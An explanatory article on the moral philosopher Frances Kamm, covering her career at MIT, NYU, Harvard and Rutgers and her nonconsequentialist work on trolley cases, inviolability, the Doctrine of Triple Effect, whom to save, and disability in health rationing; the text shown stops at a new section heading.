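# Frances Kamm: her career, her moral philosophy and her path to writing on self-driving cars

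## Education, university posts and honours

Frances Myrna Kamm is an American moral philosopher best known for her work on when a person may harm some people to save others. She has taught at New York University (NYU), Harvard and Rutgers. Her ten books, all published by Oxford University Press, cover abortion, death, war, rights and the allocation of scarce medical resources. She usually argues by comparing imagined emergencies that differ in some small respect, to see whether the difference changes what someone may do.

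Kamm defends nonconsequentialism, the view that consequences can matter but that bringing about the greater good is not always right. Consequentialism, its opposite, holds that the rightness of conduct depends only on how good or bad its expected consequences are. Some consequentialists apply this test to each act, others to the rules that acts follow. In *Nonconsequentialism*, Kamm (2013) writes that two acts may have the same consequences and yet one may be right and the other wrong. She adds that consequentialists can count a very wide range of things as bad, including killings themselves. But they must still aim for the best total outcome, and so for the fewest killings, even if that requires killing someone.

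### Three cases and the trolley problem

The Transplant Case shows what is at stake. A doctor has five patients who will all die unless they receive organs, and she can save them only by killing a healthy person for his. Each of the six counts equally, and five survivors are a better outcome than one. A consequentialist who judges acts one at a time has to say that the doctor should kill. Kamm's intuitive judgement, which many people share, is that she may not. (An intuitive judgement here is a considered verdict on a particular case, made before one has a principle that explains it.)

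An obvious explanation is that killing is worse than letting die. The doctor kills one person if she operates but only lets five die if she does nothing. The Side-track Case casts doubt on this explanation. A runaway trolley, or tram, will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one other person. This too is a choice between killing one and letting five die, yet most people think it permissible to divert the trolley, as the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve (2009) notes in *In Search of the Deep Structure of Morality*, his interview with Kamm.

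In the Bridge Case, the trolley is again heading for five people, but it must first pass under a bridge. The only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off the bridge into its path, which kills him. One person would again die to save five, yet many people who would divert the trolley would not push the man.

The trolley problem is the question of why some ways of killing fewer people to save more seem permissible and others do not. In *Who Turned the Trolley?*, Kamm (2013) traces it to Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. Foot imagined the driver of the trolley and argued that he may turn it toward one person because he will otherwise kill five. A doctor who could kill one person to save five is in a different position, because he would only be letting the five die if he did nothing. Thomson, who named the problem, replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch. The bystander would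 also only be letting the five die, yet it still seemed permissible for him to turn the trolley. If so, Foot's explanation is incomplete.

One response, which a consequentialist can readily accept, is that some of these judgements are mistaken. According to Voorhoeve, anyone who wants to keep all three must find a principle that fits them and show that it expresses something worth caring about. The second requirement is easy to forget, but it matters because a principle could sort the cases perfectly and still give nobody a reason to obey it.

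### Barnard, MIT and a course at Harvard

Kamm told Voorhoeve that she read some Sartre at a high school for music and art, and took an introductory course on Descartes' *Meditations* at Barnard College, the women's college of Columbia University. She liked being able to read a page or two and think about it for weeks. She originally wanted to go to medical school but was, in her words, "a complete disaster in the lab", and after a summer in psychiatric social work she decided she lacked the patience for psychiatry. She took her BA in 1969, with honours in philosophy.

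She then went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where her *Curriculum Vitae* lists graduate study in residence from 1969 to 1972. She intended to study the philosophy of psychology, and MIT appealed to her because its programme connected philosophy with psychology and linguistics. Once there, she found that the area did not interest her much, but an ethics course that Robert Nozick taught at Harvard did. Nozick was a political philosopher who would soon publish *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of strong individual rights. Kamm's doctorate is from MIT.

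Kamm credits Nozick's classes with introducing her to the case-based method. She also took much of her agenda from them, including abortion, the difference between harming people and not aiding them, and the difference between harming someone intentionally and harming them as a foreseen side effect. Many years later, when Nozick spoke at her ethics colloquium at NYU, she introduced him by saying that she had spent the last twenty years finishing the term paper for his class.

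Thomson, a professor at MIT, influenced Kamm less directly, because at the time she was not teaching the subjects she was writing about. Her class spent around half a semester on three or four pages of G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica*, a classic of early twentieth-century moral philosophy. Kamm remembers finding this maddening, but also eye-opening, because it showed her how much care a short passage could demand. She and her fellow students admired the imagination in Thomson's work on moral theory, which they discussed in Nozick's class rather than in Thomson's.

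Kamm published an article on abortion in *Feminist Studies* in 1972 and taught for a term at the University of Massachusetts in Boston in 1973. Her *Curriculum Vitae* lists her employment from 1974 to 1979 as freelance business research, but in 1976 she also reviewed a book for the *Philosophical Review* and lectured to a moral philosophy class at Wellesley College. She had gone back to New York, and she describes herself in this period as "hopeless for a while". She gives much of the credit for finishing her doctorate at all to the patience of her supervisor, Barbara Herman. NYU hired her as an instructor in September 1979, before she had the degree, and her thesis acknowledgements thank colleagues there for arranging her teaching and reducing the cost of completing the thesis from a distance. MIT awarded the doctorate in 1980.

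### The doctoral thesis

Kamm's *Problems in the Morality of Killing and Letting Die* (1980) starts from Thomson's article "A Defense of Abortion" (1971). Thomson granted, for the sake of argument, that the fetus is a person, and then asked what we may do in other situations where one person's body keeps another alive.

Kamm carefully constructs a case of this kind. Z is unconscious and dying of natural causes. Y, who owes Z nothing, saves him by taking him into Y's body. Z will recover there and can safely leave after nine months. Before then, Y no longer wants to continue, but the only way to remove Z early is for a third person to kill him. Kamm concentrates on versions in which Y would have to sacrifice something less than life to continue, and asks whether the killing is permissible.

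She concludes that Thomson's argument does not show that it is. She then offers her own, which she calls the Justice Argument. If the supported person would have died without the support, killing him to detach him from an unwilling supporter is never unjust, although it may still be impermissible for other reasons. Many people would not expect the implication that an innocent person who is not even an innocent threat to anybody can sometimes be killed without injustice. Kamm also takes the argument as evidence that killing and letting die are not morally equivalent in themselves.

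Kamm is cautious about applying this to abortion. Z existed before Y took him in, and Y rescued him from a threat he already faced, but neither is true of a fetus. She still thinks the comparison is useful, provided that any later argument accounts for the differences.

In the thesis, Kamm also disputes Nozick's view that rights are side constraints, which limit what we may do to a person even when crossing them would prevent more violations of other people's rights. Nozick held this because people are separate from one another and nobody exists merely for others to use. In Kamm's test case, I have wrongly set a bomb that will kill five people, and I then repent. I can stop it only by killing a sixth person, who is otherwise in no danger. In a second version, someone else set the bomb. The sixth person is as separate from the five in both versions, so on Nozick's view I may not kill him in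 either. Kamm considers the possibility that I may, and even should, kill him when the bomb is mine. If that is right, the sixth person's rights are not the constraints that Nozick described. Killing him would fit better with a view on which each person should above all minimize the violations that he himself commits.

By January 2003, when she spoke to Voorhoeve, Kamm had reversed her view and held that someone who has set a bomb may not kill a bystander to save his own intended victims. If what mattered was keeping one's own record as clean as possible, the bomber would have a strong reason to kill one person rather than five. Since she thought he may not, Kamm stopped explaining the prohibition by appeal to the person who acts and began looking for an explanation in the person he would kill.

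### New York University, Harvard and Rutgers

Kamm was at NYU from 1979 to 2003. She became an assistant professor in September 1980 and later an associate professor. Kamm dates her professorship there "1982–2003", but the same document lists her in the two junior ranks until January 1992, so 1982 is probably when another affiliation in that entry began. She was also professor of medicine (bioethics) at NYU's medical school and an affiliated member of the law faculty.

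Although Kamm held the medical post, she says in the interview that she has never carried a beeper on hospital wards, as some philosophers do so that doctors can ask them whether to turn off a ventilator. When she tried teaching at the medical school, she found that her audience wanted answers to specific real-life cases, while she wanted to pursue the theoretical issues behind them. Still, she went regularly to the medical centre's ethics lunches for almost two decades, and in January 1986 she helped organise a conference there on the ethics of AIDS. From 2000 to 2002 she was a consultant to the World Health Organization on fairness in population health.

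Law was at least as important a setting for Kamm's work. In 1983 and 1984 she presented her research in legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's political philosophy class at NYU's law school, and from 1984 she belonged to a discussion group of philosophers and lawyers. She also held visiting posts, including a chair in bioethics at Princeton in 1991 and professorships at Stanford and the University of California, Los Angeles.

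After a year as a visiting professor at the Harvard Kennedy School, the university's school of government, she took up a permanent post at Harvard in September 2003. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Nabs NYU Philosopher* had announced the appointment that January as a tenured joint professorship. She was the Lucius N. Littauer Professor of Philosophy and Public Policy at the Kennedy School and also a professor in the philosophy department. She combined the two fields in her teaching, which included a course for policy students called "Killing and Letting Die in Public Policy". She held both posts until 2018 and was also affiliated with Harvard Law School for the last two years.

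She left for Rutgers University in New Jersey, where she had been a visiting professor in spring 2017. That June, *Kamm from Harvard to Rutgers*, on Leiter Reports, reported that she had accepted a senior offer and would start in autumn 2018. Her 2026 profile at Harvard's Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, *Frances M. Kamm*, gives her current Rutgers titles as Henry Rutgers University Professor of Philosophy and Distinguished Professor of Philosophy, and lists her two Harvard professorships as emerita.

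### Fellowships, lectures and the APA presidency

Kamm held a Guggenheim Fellowship in 1998–99, by which time she had published three books, including both volumes of *Morality, Mortality*. The Guggenheim Foundation awards these grants in open competition to scholars, scientists and artists who have produced a substantial body of work, to give them time for more.

The conferences held on her work are a better measure of her standing among philosophers. In August 2007 the University of Oslo held "Themes in the Philosophy of F. M. Kamm", in the same month that she gave its annual lecture in moral philosophy. Oxford held "The Moral Philosophy of Frances Kamm" on 29 November 2008, while she was there to give the Uehiro Lectures, a series on practical ethics. Her lectures dealt with torture, terrorism and the reasons for starting a war, and became the book *Ethics for Enemies* (2011). Between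 the two conferences, the Rutgers law school in Camden held a two-day meeting on her book *Intricate Ethics* (2007). The participants at these events did not necessarily agree with her. Journal symposia on *Intricate Ethics* in 2008 and 2010 printed her replies alongside the commentators' discussions.

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, an honorary society that elects members from the sciences, arts and public life, made Kamm a fellow in 2011. The academy's *Frances Myrna Kamm* lists her under philosophy and describes her field as ethical theory and practical problems in medicine and law.

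Two years later she gave the Tanner Lectures on Human Values at the University of California, Berkeley. Both lectures were about the trolley problem, and in them she asked who may turn the trolley and how. The lectures appeared in 2015 as *The Trolley Problem Mysteries*, with her responses to commentators.

Her newest honour is the presidency of the Eastern Division of the American Philosophical Association (APA), the main professional body for philosophers in the United States. She was elected vice president in spring 2025, beginning a three-year term with one year each as vice president, president and past president, according to the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *Frances Kamm Elected Vice President of the American Philosophical Association (Eastern Division)* (2025). She is president for 2026–27 and will serve as past president until 2028. T. M. Scanlon, her former colleague in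 the Harvard philosophy department and a commentator on *Intricate Ethics*, was president in 2002–03, according to the Center's *Frances Kamm Elected President of American Philosophical Association Eastern Division* (2026). The vice president for 2026–27 is Liz Camp, also of Rutgers. According to Rutgers University, it had been almost thirty years since one department supplied both officers.

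## How Kamm reasons from cases, and when she allows harming some to save others

### From a case to a principle

Kamm starts by imagining a case in full detail. She told Voorhoeve that she has no considered judgement about a case until she has "a visual experience of it". In a trolley case, this means settling which way the side track runs and whether it loops back. Once she has a judgement about what someone may do, she asks which feature of the case led her to it. She changes the case to test her answer and proposes a principle that fits all her judgements so far. Usually a new case conflicts with the principle, and she revises it. When a principle fits, she asks whether it expresses something that matters morally, such as an idea of how people should relate to one another.

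The Side-track and Transplant Cases illustrate this. The doctor needs the patient's organs to save the others, whereas the bystander could save people by turning the trolley even if the side track were empty. So perhaps we may cause a death as a side effect of saving more people, but not as a means of saving them.

Philippa Foot had already found a case that counts against this. A doctor can save five patients with a gas that will also kill a bystander who cannot move. His death is only a side effect, yet it seems wrong to use the gas. Most writers on the trolley problem compare turning the trolley with pushing someone in front of it. Kamm focused more on the gas case, because she wanted to know why killing someone as a side effect seems permissible when turning the trolley but not when using the gas.

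Suppose that nobody can turn the trolley, but the five are sitting on a giant turntable and a bystander can swing them out of its way. Their weight in the new spot sets off a rock slide that kills someone else. Kamm thinks that the bystander may turn the table. If so, saving the five can be permissible even when it creates a new threat, since the rocks threatened nobody before. On her view, the death in both the turntable and trolley cases results from the five being out of danger. In the gas case, the death results from the steps taken to make them safe.

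### The Principle of Permissible Harm and inviolability

In *Morality, Mortality, Volume II* (1996), Kamm turned this thought into the Principle of Permissible Harm. Roughly, when harming some people is necessary to save a greater number, we may do it if the harm is an effect or an aspect of the greater good itself, but not if it comes from the means that lead to that good.

It is not obvious why this should matter, since the victim dies either way. Kamm's answer in 1996 was that each person is an end in himself, and that there is a difference between his fate depending on the good of other such ends and its depending on a chain of events that is merely useful. By 2003 she was asking of this answer, "What does this amount to?" The philosopher Baruch Brody told her that she did not need a deeper theory, because he was surer of the judgements than he would be of any theory behind them. Kamm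 disagreed, although she admitted that she might never be as confident of the theory as of the judgements.

Kamm's most developed idea about what underlies these judgements is inviolability. She uses it to answer the paradox of deontology: if violating rights is so bad, why may I not violate one person's right to prevent five violations of the same kind? Kamm argues that if I could permissibly kill one person to stop five murders, then everyone, including him and the five, would be someone others may use in this way. Since I may not, even the five who are murdered remain people whom it was wrong to kill. A person's status, in this sense, depends on what others are permitted to do to him, not on what happens to him.

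Richardson (2008), in *Discerning Subordination and Inviolability*, asks why consequentialists could not count inviolability among the goods they promote. Kamm (2008), in *Responses to Commentators on Intricate Ethics*, replies that inviolability is a status people already have, not something anyone can bring about.

Shelly Kagan's objection is harder to answer. The more inviolable people are, the less others may do to save them, and "saveability" also seems to be a mark of a person's importance. Kamm told Voorhoeve that we should measure saveability one individual at a time, for instance by how large a loss we would impose on someone else to save that person from drowning. How many people we would kill to save a thousand depends on the size of the group, just as someone might give up a valuable jug for a large enough pile of knick-knacks without thinking highly of any of them. Voorhoeve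 replied that we can still learn something about the value of each knick-knack from how many it takes. Kamm then appealed to Judith Jarvis Thomson's view that we should compare losses person by person, which will not persuade anyone who thinks that numbers matter here.

Voorhoeve also asked why we should not make ourselves even more inviolable by forbidding people to turn the trolley. Kamm answered that we do not get to choose our status, and that morality is more like a grammar, in which nobody can change one rule and leave the rest alone. But she conceded that she could not yet put into words the conception of a person from which the rules are supposed to follow. In *Intricate Ethics*, his review of her next major book on the subject, the philosopher Jeffrey Brand-Ballard finds that the book makes little progress on this point either.

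### The Doctrines of Double and Triple Effect

The Doctrine of Double Effect is an older principle for cases like these. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, under this principle it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of a good result, even though causing the same harm as a means to that result would be wrong.

In the Side-track Case, the trolley kills the one person as it moves away from the five. His death is a side effect that does nothing to help them, and saving five lives is important enough to outweigh it, so Double Effect permits turning the trolley. Kamm's principle also permits it, but for a different reason. Because the trolley is the only threat to the five, its moving away is their becoming safe, rather than a cause of their becoming safe later. In *Intricate Ethics* (2007), she calls the rescue the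 "noncausal flip side" of the trolley's movement. The one person therefore dies as a result of the rescue itself, not of an earlier step towards it.

In the Bridge Case, someone pushes a stranger into the trolley's path. The trolley kills him, and his body stops it, which saves the five. Double Effect forbids the push because whoever pushes him intends the collision as a means. Kamm's principle also forbids it, because the push saves the five only through the harm to him.

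The two principles give different verdicts on the Loop Case, which Thomson devised. The side track curves back to the five, so the trolley would reach them from the other direction if hitting the one person did not stop it. As before, turning the trolley takes it away from the five and kills the one, but now the five survive only because it hits him. Philosophers usually assume that a rational person intends the means to her end. If so, the bystander intends the collision, and Double Effect forbids turning the trolley. Yet Thomson judged that the bystander may turn it, and Kamm agrees.

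Kamm departs from the usual assumption by distinguishing doing something in order to produce an effect from doing it because the effect will occur. Her wartime example is a raid on a munitions plant that will also kill some children. If the children survived, their parents would quickly rebuild the plant, so bombing it would be pointless. The raid is worthwhile only because the parents will be grieving. Even so, the aim is to destroy the munitions, and it would be wrong to do anything extra to ensure the children died.

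The bystander in the Loop Case is in a similar position. He turns the trolley to stop it from hitting the five from the front. He would not turn it if it were going to loop round and kill them anyway, so he acts because it will hit the one. But he may not give the trolley an extra push to make it hit the one, beyond what it takes to get it away from the five.

Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect distinguishes effects we intend, effects we merely foresee, and effects we don't intend but must expect in order to be willing to act. A lesser evil may be an effect of this third kind if a greater good that we cause justifies it, but we must not aim at the evil. Under this doctrine, turning the trolley in the Loop Case is permissible, but pushing the stranger off the bridge is still wrong.

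Some critics reject the explanation. Liao (2008), in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*, argues that even if Kamm's distinction is sound, it does not seem to apply to the Loop Case, and he doubts that it matters morally. Michael Otsuka (2008) also criticizes the explanation in *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem*. According to Kamm, Otsuka thinks the bystander does intend to hit the one person, although he withdrew an argument for this that relied on a second looping case. He also agreed that a "Rescue Test" could still be used against him. The test presumably draws on Kamm's view that a bystander should help the one person escape from the loop, even though the five will then die. Someone who intended the collision would have a reason to leave the person there.

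Richardson has a simpler solution. He thinks it is wrong to turn the trolley in the Loop Case, which would let him explain inviolability as a ban on harming some people as a means to benefiting others. But his solution requires rejecting Thomson's judgement that turning the trolley is permissible, which is a serious drawback for anyone who shares it.

### Productive purity

The Doctrine of Triple Effect concerns an agent's reasons. But Kamm thinks a driver may turn the trolley away from the five even if he does it only because his enemy is on the side track, so she also needs a principle about the act itself. *Intricate Ethics* contains a refined principle of this kind, the Doctrine of Productive Purity, which Brand-Ballard describes as absorbing both the Principle of Permissible Harm and Triple Effect.

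The principle has two clauses. The first covers harms that are not sufficiently justified at the outset. A greater good cannot justify such a harm if the harm is necessary to produce that good. It can justify the harm if part of the good causes it, even when the harm then helps to sustain the good. Under the second clause, an act is permissible only if its harms could be caused in this way by part of a greater good, with a possible exception for indirect side effects.

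Kamm's argument depends on the difference between producing a good and sustaining it. In the Loop Case, turning the trolley frees the five from the threat they originally faced. Hitting the one person only prevents a new threat, created by the turn, from undoing this. Kamm contrasts this with the Tractor Case, in which a trolley and a deadly tractor are both heading for the five. If a bystander turns the trolley, it will gently push one person into the path of the tractor, which will kill him and stop. Kamm thinks turning the trolley in this case is wrong, because the tractor was already heading for the five and so the man's death has to produce part of the rescue.

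In *Off Her Trolley?*, a consequentialist's review of the book, Norcross (2008) compares this to Ptolemaic astronomy, in which astronomers kept adding circles to their model of the heavens to fit what they saw. If being hit from the front and being hit from behind are separate threats, he asks, why not being hit at different speeds? Suppose a large man is about to cross the track, and speeding up the trolley would make it hit him and stop. That would rid the five of the threat of being hit at the original speed. Kamm has a good reply. Apart from hitting the man, speeding up the trolley does nothing for the five, whereas turning it gets it away from them. Speeding it up would have a point independent of hitting the man if it made the trolley jump over the five.

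Two of Norcross's other examples are more troublesome. In one, turning the trolley onto the side track will sever the victim's head, which will roll down a hill. That detail surely does not make it wrong to turn the trolley. But suppose a tractor is also heading for the five, and the head will stop it. If the Tractor Case is any guide, turning the trolley is now wrong. Kamm's principle can explain the change, because with a tractor on its way, turning the trolley no longer saves anyone by itself. It is still strange that turning the trolley becomes wrong when the decapitation would help save the five.

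In the other example, a missile can save many people from a meteor. A general can throw a grenade into the launch room, where the blast will push a dead body onto the launch button but also kill an unconscious scientist. The scientist's death seems to be a side effect. Then the general learns that a safety mechanism blocks the launch if it detects anyone alive in the room, which makes the death a means. Norcross thinks that the morality of saving the many cannot depend on how the trigger works, and accuses nonconsequentialists of "fetishizing certain causal processes". Kamm answers that she is concerned with the causal processes that an act makes necessary, not with those that actually occur or with how many links they have. This corrects Norcross's account of her view, but the safety mechanism does make the scientist's death necessary, so her reply does not answer his example.

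### Who turns the trolley, and how

By the time Kamm gave her Tanner Lectures, Thomson had changed her mind, arguing in 2008 that the driver may turn the trolley but a bystander may not. *The Trolley Problem Mysteries* therefore discusses who may turn the trolley before it discusses how.

Thomson imagined a bystander who can let the five die, turn the trolley onto a workman, or turn it onto himself. She argued that someone who wants to do a good deed should make the sacrifice it requires himself if he can. The bystander does not have to give up his life, but if he won't, he may not take the workman's life instead. He also may not turn the trolley onto the workman when he cannot turn it onto himself, because he would be forcing on the workman a sacrifice that he would refuse to make, and the workman has not agreed to die. The driver's situation is different because he will kill five people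 unless he turns the trolley.

Kamm thinks this argument rules out too much. If I have a life preserver that I do not need, I may throw it to five drowning people and let another person drown, even though I would not have to drown to save them and he does not consent. This is letting someone die, not killing him, but Thomson's argument about who should bear the loss does not depend on that difference. I may also put a shield around five people, knowing that the trolley will bounce off it towards someone else. Kamm adds that imposing a loss on someone is not the same as requiring him to volunteer for it. The workman may resist, or even send the trolley back.

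She also argues that Thomson gives the driver too much freedom. On Thomson's principle, a person must not kill five if he can kill one instead. But Kamm thinks the driver may not press a button that topples a large man off a bridge in front of the trolley, even if that is the only way to avoid killing the five. And if the driver has fallen off the trolley and can reach a switch beside the track, she thinks he may turn it, although he would only be letting the five die if he did not.

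If she is right about both cases, whether a killing is permissible depends mainly on how the person comes to be killed. A bystander or driver who turns the trolley substitutes one person for five. If either topples a man to stop it, he is subordinated to the five, because he is harmed for his usefulness to them. The driver may have a duty to turn the trolley where the bystander only has permission, but the relation between the one and the five is the same.

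Kamm then offers what she considers a stronger argument for Thomson's conclusion. A trolley is heading for eight people. A bystander can turn it towards one person, or towards his own life-support machine, which is keeping five others alive and which he has no duty to provide. Kamm thinks he should let it destroy the machine. If so, he should let five die rather than kill one, and it is puzzling why he may kill one to save the five on the track in the Side-track Case. She tentatively answers that the five on the machine would have no complaint, since he may withdraw his help, whereas the five on the track would have a complaint about being hit. Who turns the trolley can therefore sometimes matter, because it can affect whether anyone has a complaint.

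Thomson, Thomas Hurka and Kagan wrote the comments in the book. Lillehammer reports in *The Trolley Problem* that Thomson regretted in hers "having muddied the water" by using the name "trolley problem" first for the question about the driver and later for the one about the bystander. She did not think it had done any real harm.

Hurka had raised a more damaging objection, which Kamm accepts in the second lecture. Suppose again that a trolley and a tractor are heading for the five. As the trolley turns, it kills one person and presses a switch that stops the tractor. The death does not help anyone, and turning the trolley seems permissible. But moving the trolley away does not by itself make the five safe, because the tractor is still coming, so the Principle of Permissible Harm does not allow the turn. Kamm suggests giving weight to the fact that the turn removes one threat to the five,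 even if something else must stop the tractor.

According to Lillehammer, Kamm still holds in her 2023 chapter "Nonconsequentialism in Light of the Trolley Problem" that a bystander may turn the trolley, and bases this on the Doctrine of Productive Purity, the idea that goods brought about improperly are not morally justified. She sets out further conditions for turning it and connects them with ideas about persons and their relations to one another.

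### Can judgements about cases support a theory?

Kamm relies mainly on her own judgements. She believes one person who analyses her own judgements carefully will achieve more than a survey of everyone's. Peter Unger, a former colleague at NYU, calls her a "preservationist" because she rarely reaches conclusions far from everyday morality. He has constructed cases that seem to show how easily such judgements shift.

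Norcross tried one of them on several of his classes. A trolley is heading for six people. A bystander can do nothing, turn it onto three others, stop it with a second trolley whose two passengers will die, or stop it by steering a large man on motorised roller skates into its path. Between 75 and 85 per cent of the students who saw all four options said that using the man on skates was permissible. Other students saw only the first and last options, and in every class but one, between 65 and 75 per cent of them said that the bystander must do nothing. Yet students in both groups agreed that having the two middle options available made no moral difference. The order of the cases also affected the answers. More than 95 per cent of Norcross's students would divert the trolley if he asked about it first, but a much smaller majority would if he began with the Transplant Case.

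In *Intricate Ethics*, Kamm replies to Unger partly by reporting that she does not share the judgements he expects his readers to have. Brand-Ballard thinks this is unfair, because Kamm needs her own readers to share her judgements. Kamm could also reply that an extra option sometimes changes what is permissible, as she argues elsewhere, but Norcross's students denied that it did so here. Norcross's results are a reason to distrust a judgement formed from a single version of a case, but they do not favour either answer about the man on skates.

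The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people mind losing something more than failing to gain it, and that this can make their choices irrational. If harming someone seems worse than not aiding him only because we see the first as a loss and the second as a missed gain, the judgement may be a mistake. Kamm argues that the distinction between harming and not aiding is separate from the one between losses and missed gains, and Brand-Ballard finds her case powerful. For example, a drowning man whom nobody helps loses his life, although nobody has harmed him.

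Kamm accepts that everyone could share a judgement and be wrong. When the psychologist Marc Hauser told her that people in different cultures distinguish the Side-track Case from the Bridge Case, she answered that agreement does not show that there is a good reason to act on the judgement. Brand-Ballard observes that Hauser's experiments covered only basic cases. Kamm's theory depends on much subtler ones. She thinks, for example, that someone may drive five dying people to hospital even if vibrations from the car will topple roadside rocks onto a bystander, but not if the road is made of loose rocks that the car will send tumbling onto the bystander. Norcross tested many of her judgements on students, colleagues, friends and family, most of them not consequentialists. He says that for many of those judgements, including some that seem crucial to her argument, he found nobody who agreed with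 her.

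## Whom to save, and her books on death, abortion and war

In the first volume of *Morality, Mortality* (1993), subtitled *Death and Whom to Save From It*, Kamm considers how to choose whom to help when we cannot help everyone. These choices differ from the trolley cases, where saving five people means harming someone else. A hospital with one organ and two dying patients has to choose between them, but it does not harm the patient it turns away. Kamm begins with why death is bad, then asks whether we should always save the greater number or do the most good, and ends with how to distribute organs for transplant.

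### Why death is bad for the person who dies

Epicurus argued that death cannot be bad for us, because once we are dead we no longer exist. A common reply is that death deprives us of the good things more life would have brought. Kamm thinks this is true but incomplete. Someone born later than he might have been also misses good things, yet hardly anyone minds this as much as dying early. She adds that death takes away something a person already has, and that it means everything is over for him.

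To isolate this last point, she imagines a man who can spend a long time unconscious and then live out the rest of his life. He would get no more life than if he carried on now. If he still has a reason to delay, he must dislike something about death besides missing out on good things. Samuel Scheffler has suggested that death is bad partly because it ends the self that has framed a person's whole existence. In her reply to critics, *Bioethical Prescriptions* (2015), Kamm doubts that this can explain why someone would have a reason to put off a life of constant contentment.

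### Should the numbers count?

In *Should the numbers count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek denied that we must save a larger group rather than a smaller one just because it is larger. He argued that each death is a loss to the person who dies, and nobody suffers five deaths. If a drug could save either one stranger or five, Taurek would toss a coin.

Kamm's answer takes three steps. Suppose we can save either Ann or both Bob and Carol. It is worse if Bob and Carol both die than if only Bob dies, even though it is no worse for Bob. From an impartial point of view, Ann's death is as bad as Bob's. We can therefore put Ann in Bob's place as the only one who dies, so it is worse if Bob and Carol die than if Ann does.

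Taurek would resist the second step because, for Ann, her own death is much worse than Bob's, and for Bob the reverse is true. Kamm therefore needs an impartial point of view. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), she argues for one by imagining that Jim and Joe alternate headaches, so that when Jim's starts, Joe's stops. Each change is good for one man and bad for the other, but it makes sense to say that things are no better or worse overall.

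A nonconsequentialist can't decide whom to save just by showing that one outcome is better, since bringing it about might be unfair to Ann. Kamm describes three procedures for choosing between one person and five, and considers each fair. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, rejects all three. He thinks only a coin toss would be fair, but that we should save the five without tossing a coin because the greater good outweighs the unfairness. So he and Kamm can agree on whom to save but disagree about whether the one person has a complaint.

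Kamm returned to the subject in *Aggregation and two moral methods* (2005), where she discusses Michael Otsuka's criticism of her argument and of a related one by T. M. Scanlon. Their dispute is partly about balancing, in which we set one person's claim against another's and let any people left over break the tie. Counting people this way does not conflict with her view that each of them is inviolable. She told Voorhoeve that if she can protect either one person or five others from having their rights violated, without mistreating anyone, she should protect the five.

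### The doctor, the janitor and the river

Kamm did not always favor saving the greater number, however. Suppose a doctor and a janitor both need the same organ to survive, and the doctor would go on to save five other people. Kamm judged that the doctor should not have priority. This seems to support the principle that we should not treat people merely as means, since the janitor would otherwise die for being less useful.

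Kamm then thought of another case, in which someone has several organs to give out but is too weak to cross a river. One organ can save either A or B, who are both on the near side, and the rest can save five people on the far side. With a new organ, B would be strong enough to take the other organs across, but A would not. Kamm thinks B may have priority.

Choosing the more useful candidate saves five more people in both cases, so the number saved cannot explain the difference. Kamm's explanation is that B is useful to people who need the organs being distributed, whereas the doctor is useful to people who need his services. B's strength therefore affects how well the distributor can use the organs, but the doctor's skill does not, no matter how many patients are waiting for him.

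Voorhoeve suggested that this judgement might be a habit from ordinary life. We usually expect people to use their own resources well, but not to work out everything that the people they help will do later. That division of responsibility has no point in an imaginary case where we know what will happen. Kamm answered that she still saw a difference when she imagined the doctor going straight from his treatment to operate on five people whom only he can save. This shows that she is not overlooking the five patients, but a habit could persist even when someone knows all the facts.

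Kamm also questioned the principle that had seemed to explain the first case. Voorhoeve said that choosing B does not treat her merely as a means, because the organ saves her life and she would presumably agree to carry the others. Kamm thinks the choice does treat A merely as a means, since he will die because he cannot help the distributor reach the five. If it is still permissible to choose B, the principle is too general.

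### A life and a sore throat

Suppose we can either save Ann, or save Bob and also cure Carol's sore throat. Kamm thinks Ann should keep an equal chance of survival, even though the argument against Taurek seems to favour saving Bob, since the two deaths are equally bad and curing Carol makes the outcome better. She considers the cure an irrelevant good, a benefit too small to help decide which person receives a much larger one.

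Her explanation combines two points of view, a combination she calls "sobjectivity". An impartial distributor has no reason to prefer Ann's survival to Bob's, but it matters a great deal to each of them who survives. If we take this seriously, we should not deprive Ann of a 50 per cent chance of living so that someone else can avoid a sore throat. In *Are there irrelevant utilities?* (reissued 1998), a chapter of the same volume, Kamm argues that extra benefits should sometimes count. Carol's life counted in the earlier case because she had as much at stake as Ann.

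### Disability and health rationing

Irrelevant goods matter in health policy because planners often score treatments by how much health they produce per dollar, a method called cost-effectiveness analysis. A year of very healthy life counts as 1, and a year in worse health counts as less. While advising the World Health Organization, Kamm wrote "Equity and Health" for its 2002 volume on ways of summarizing a population's health. Around the same time, she began asking what such measures imply for disabled people.

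If two patients would live equally long, saving a nondisabled one scores higher than saving one with an incurable disability. The philosopher Peter Singer accepts this result. He argues that the only alternative is to deny that disability makes a life less good in terms of health, which would leave no reason to cure or prevent it.

In *Cost Effectiveness Analysis and Fairness*, Kamm replies that there is another option, because the same fact can give us a reason to act in one context and be irrelevant in another. A paralysed finger makes life slightly worse, so we have a reason to fix it. But suppose two people have pneumonia, only one can have the drug, and one of them has a missing finger. Both want to live, and Kamm thinks the finger should make no difference to whom we save.

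Kamm allows that disability can sometimes matter. If a nondisabled patient would live for twenty years after surgery and a disabled one for only two, because his disability prevents him from exercising, it may not be unfair to choose the nondisabled patient. She also imagines two people with paraplegia and fatal heart disease. If the heart medicine would also cure the paraplegia of only one of them, she suggests that it might be right to give that person the medicine. But this does not mean that we may prefer someone who was never paralysed to someone with permanent paraplegia.

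This last distinction is hard to defend, because in both cases the person we choose will be able to walk and the other would not have been. Kamm answers that it matters how bad paraplegia is and that our own treatment would cure it, but she presents this as her sense of the cases rather than a worked-out principle.

In *Allocation of scarce resources, disability, and parity* (2023), she looks for a firmer basis in the idea of parity. Two things are on a par if they are comparable but neither better than the other nor exactly equal. Slightly improving one may not make it the better of the two, just as curing a sore throat does not settle whose life to save. Kamm adds a notion of moral parity, on which moral equals are not simply interchangeable, even if their lives differ in value. Her *Response to commentary on "Allocation of scarce resources, disability, and parity"* (2024) considers whether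 a difference that matters between two candidates still matters when acting on it would affect other people's chances of being saved.

### Can many small benefits outweigh a life?

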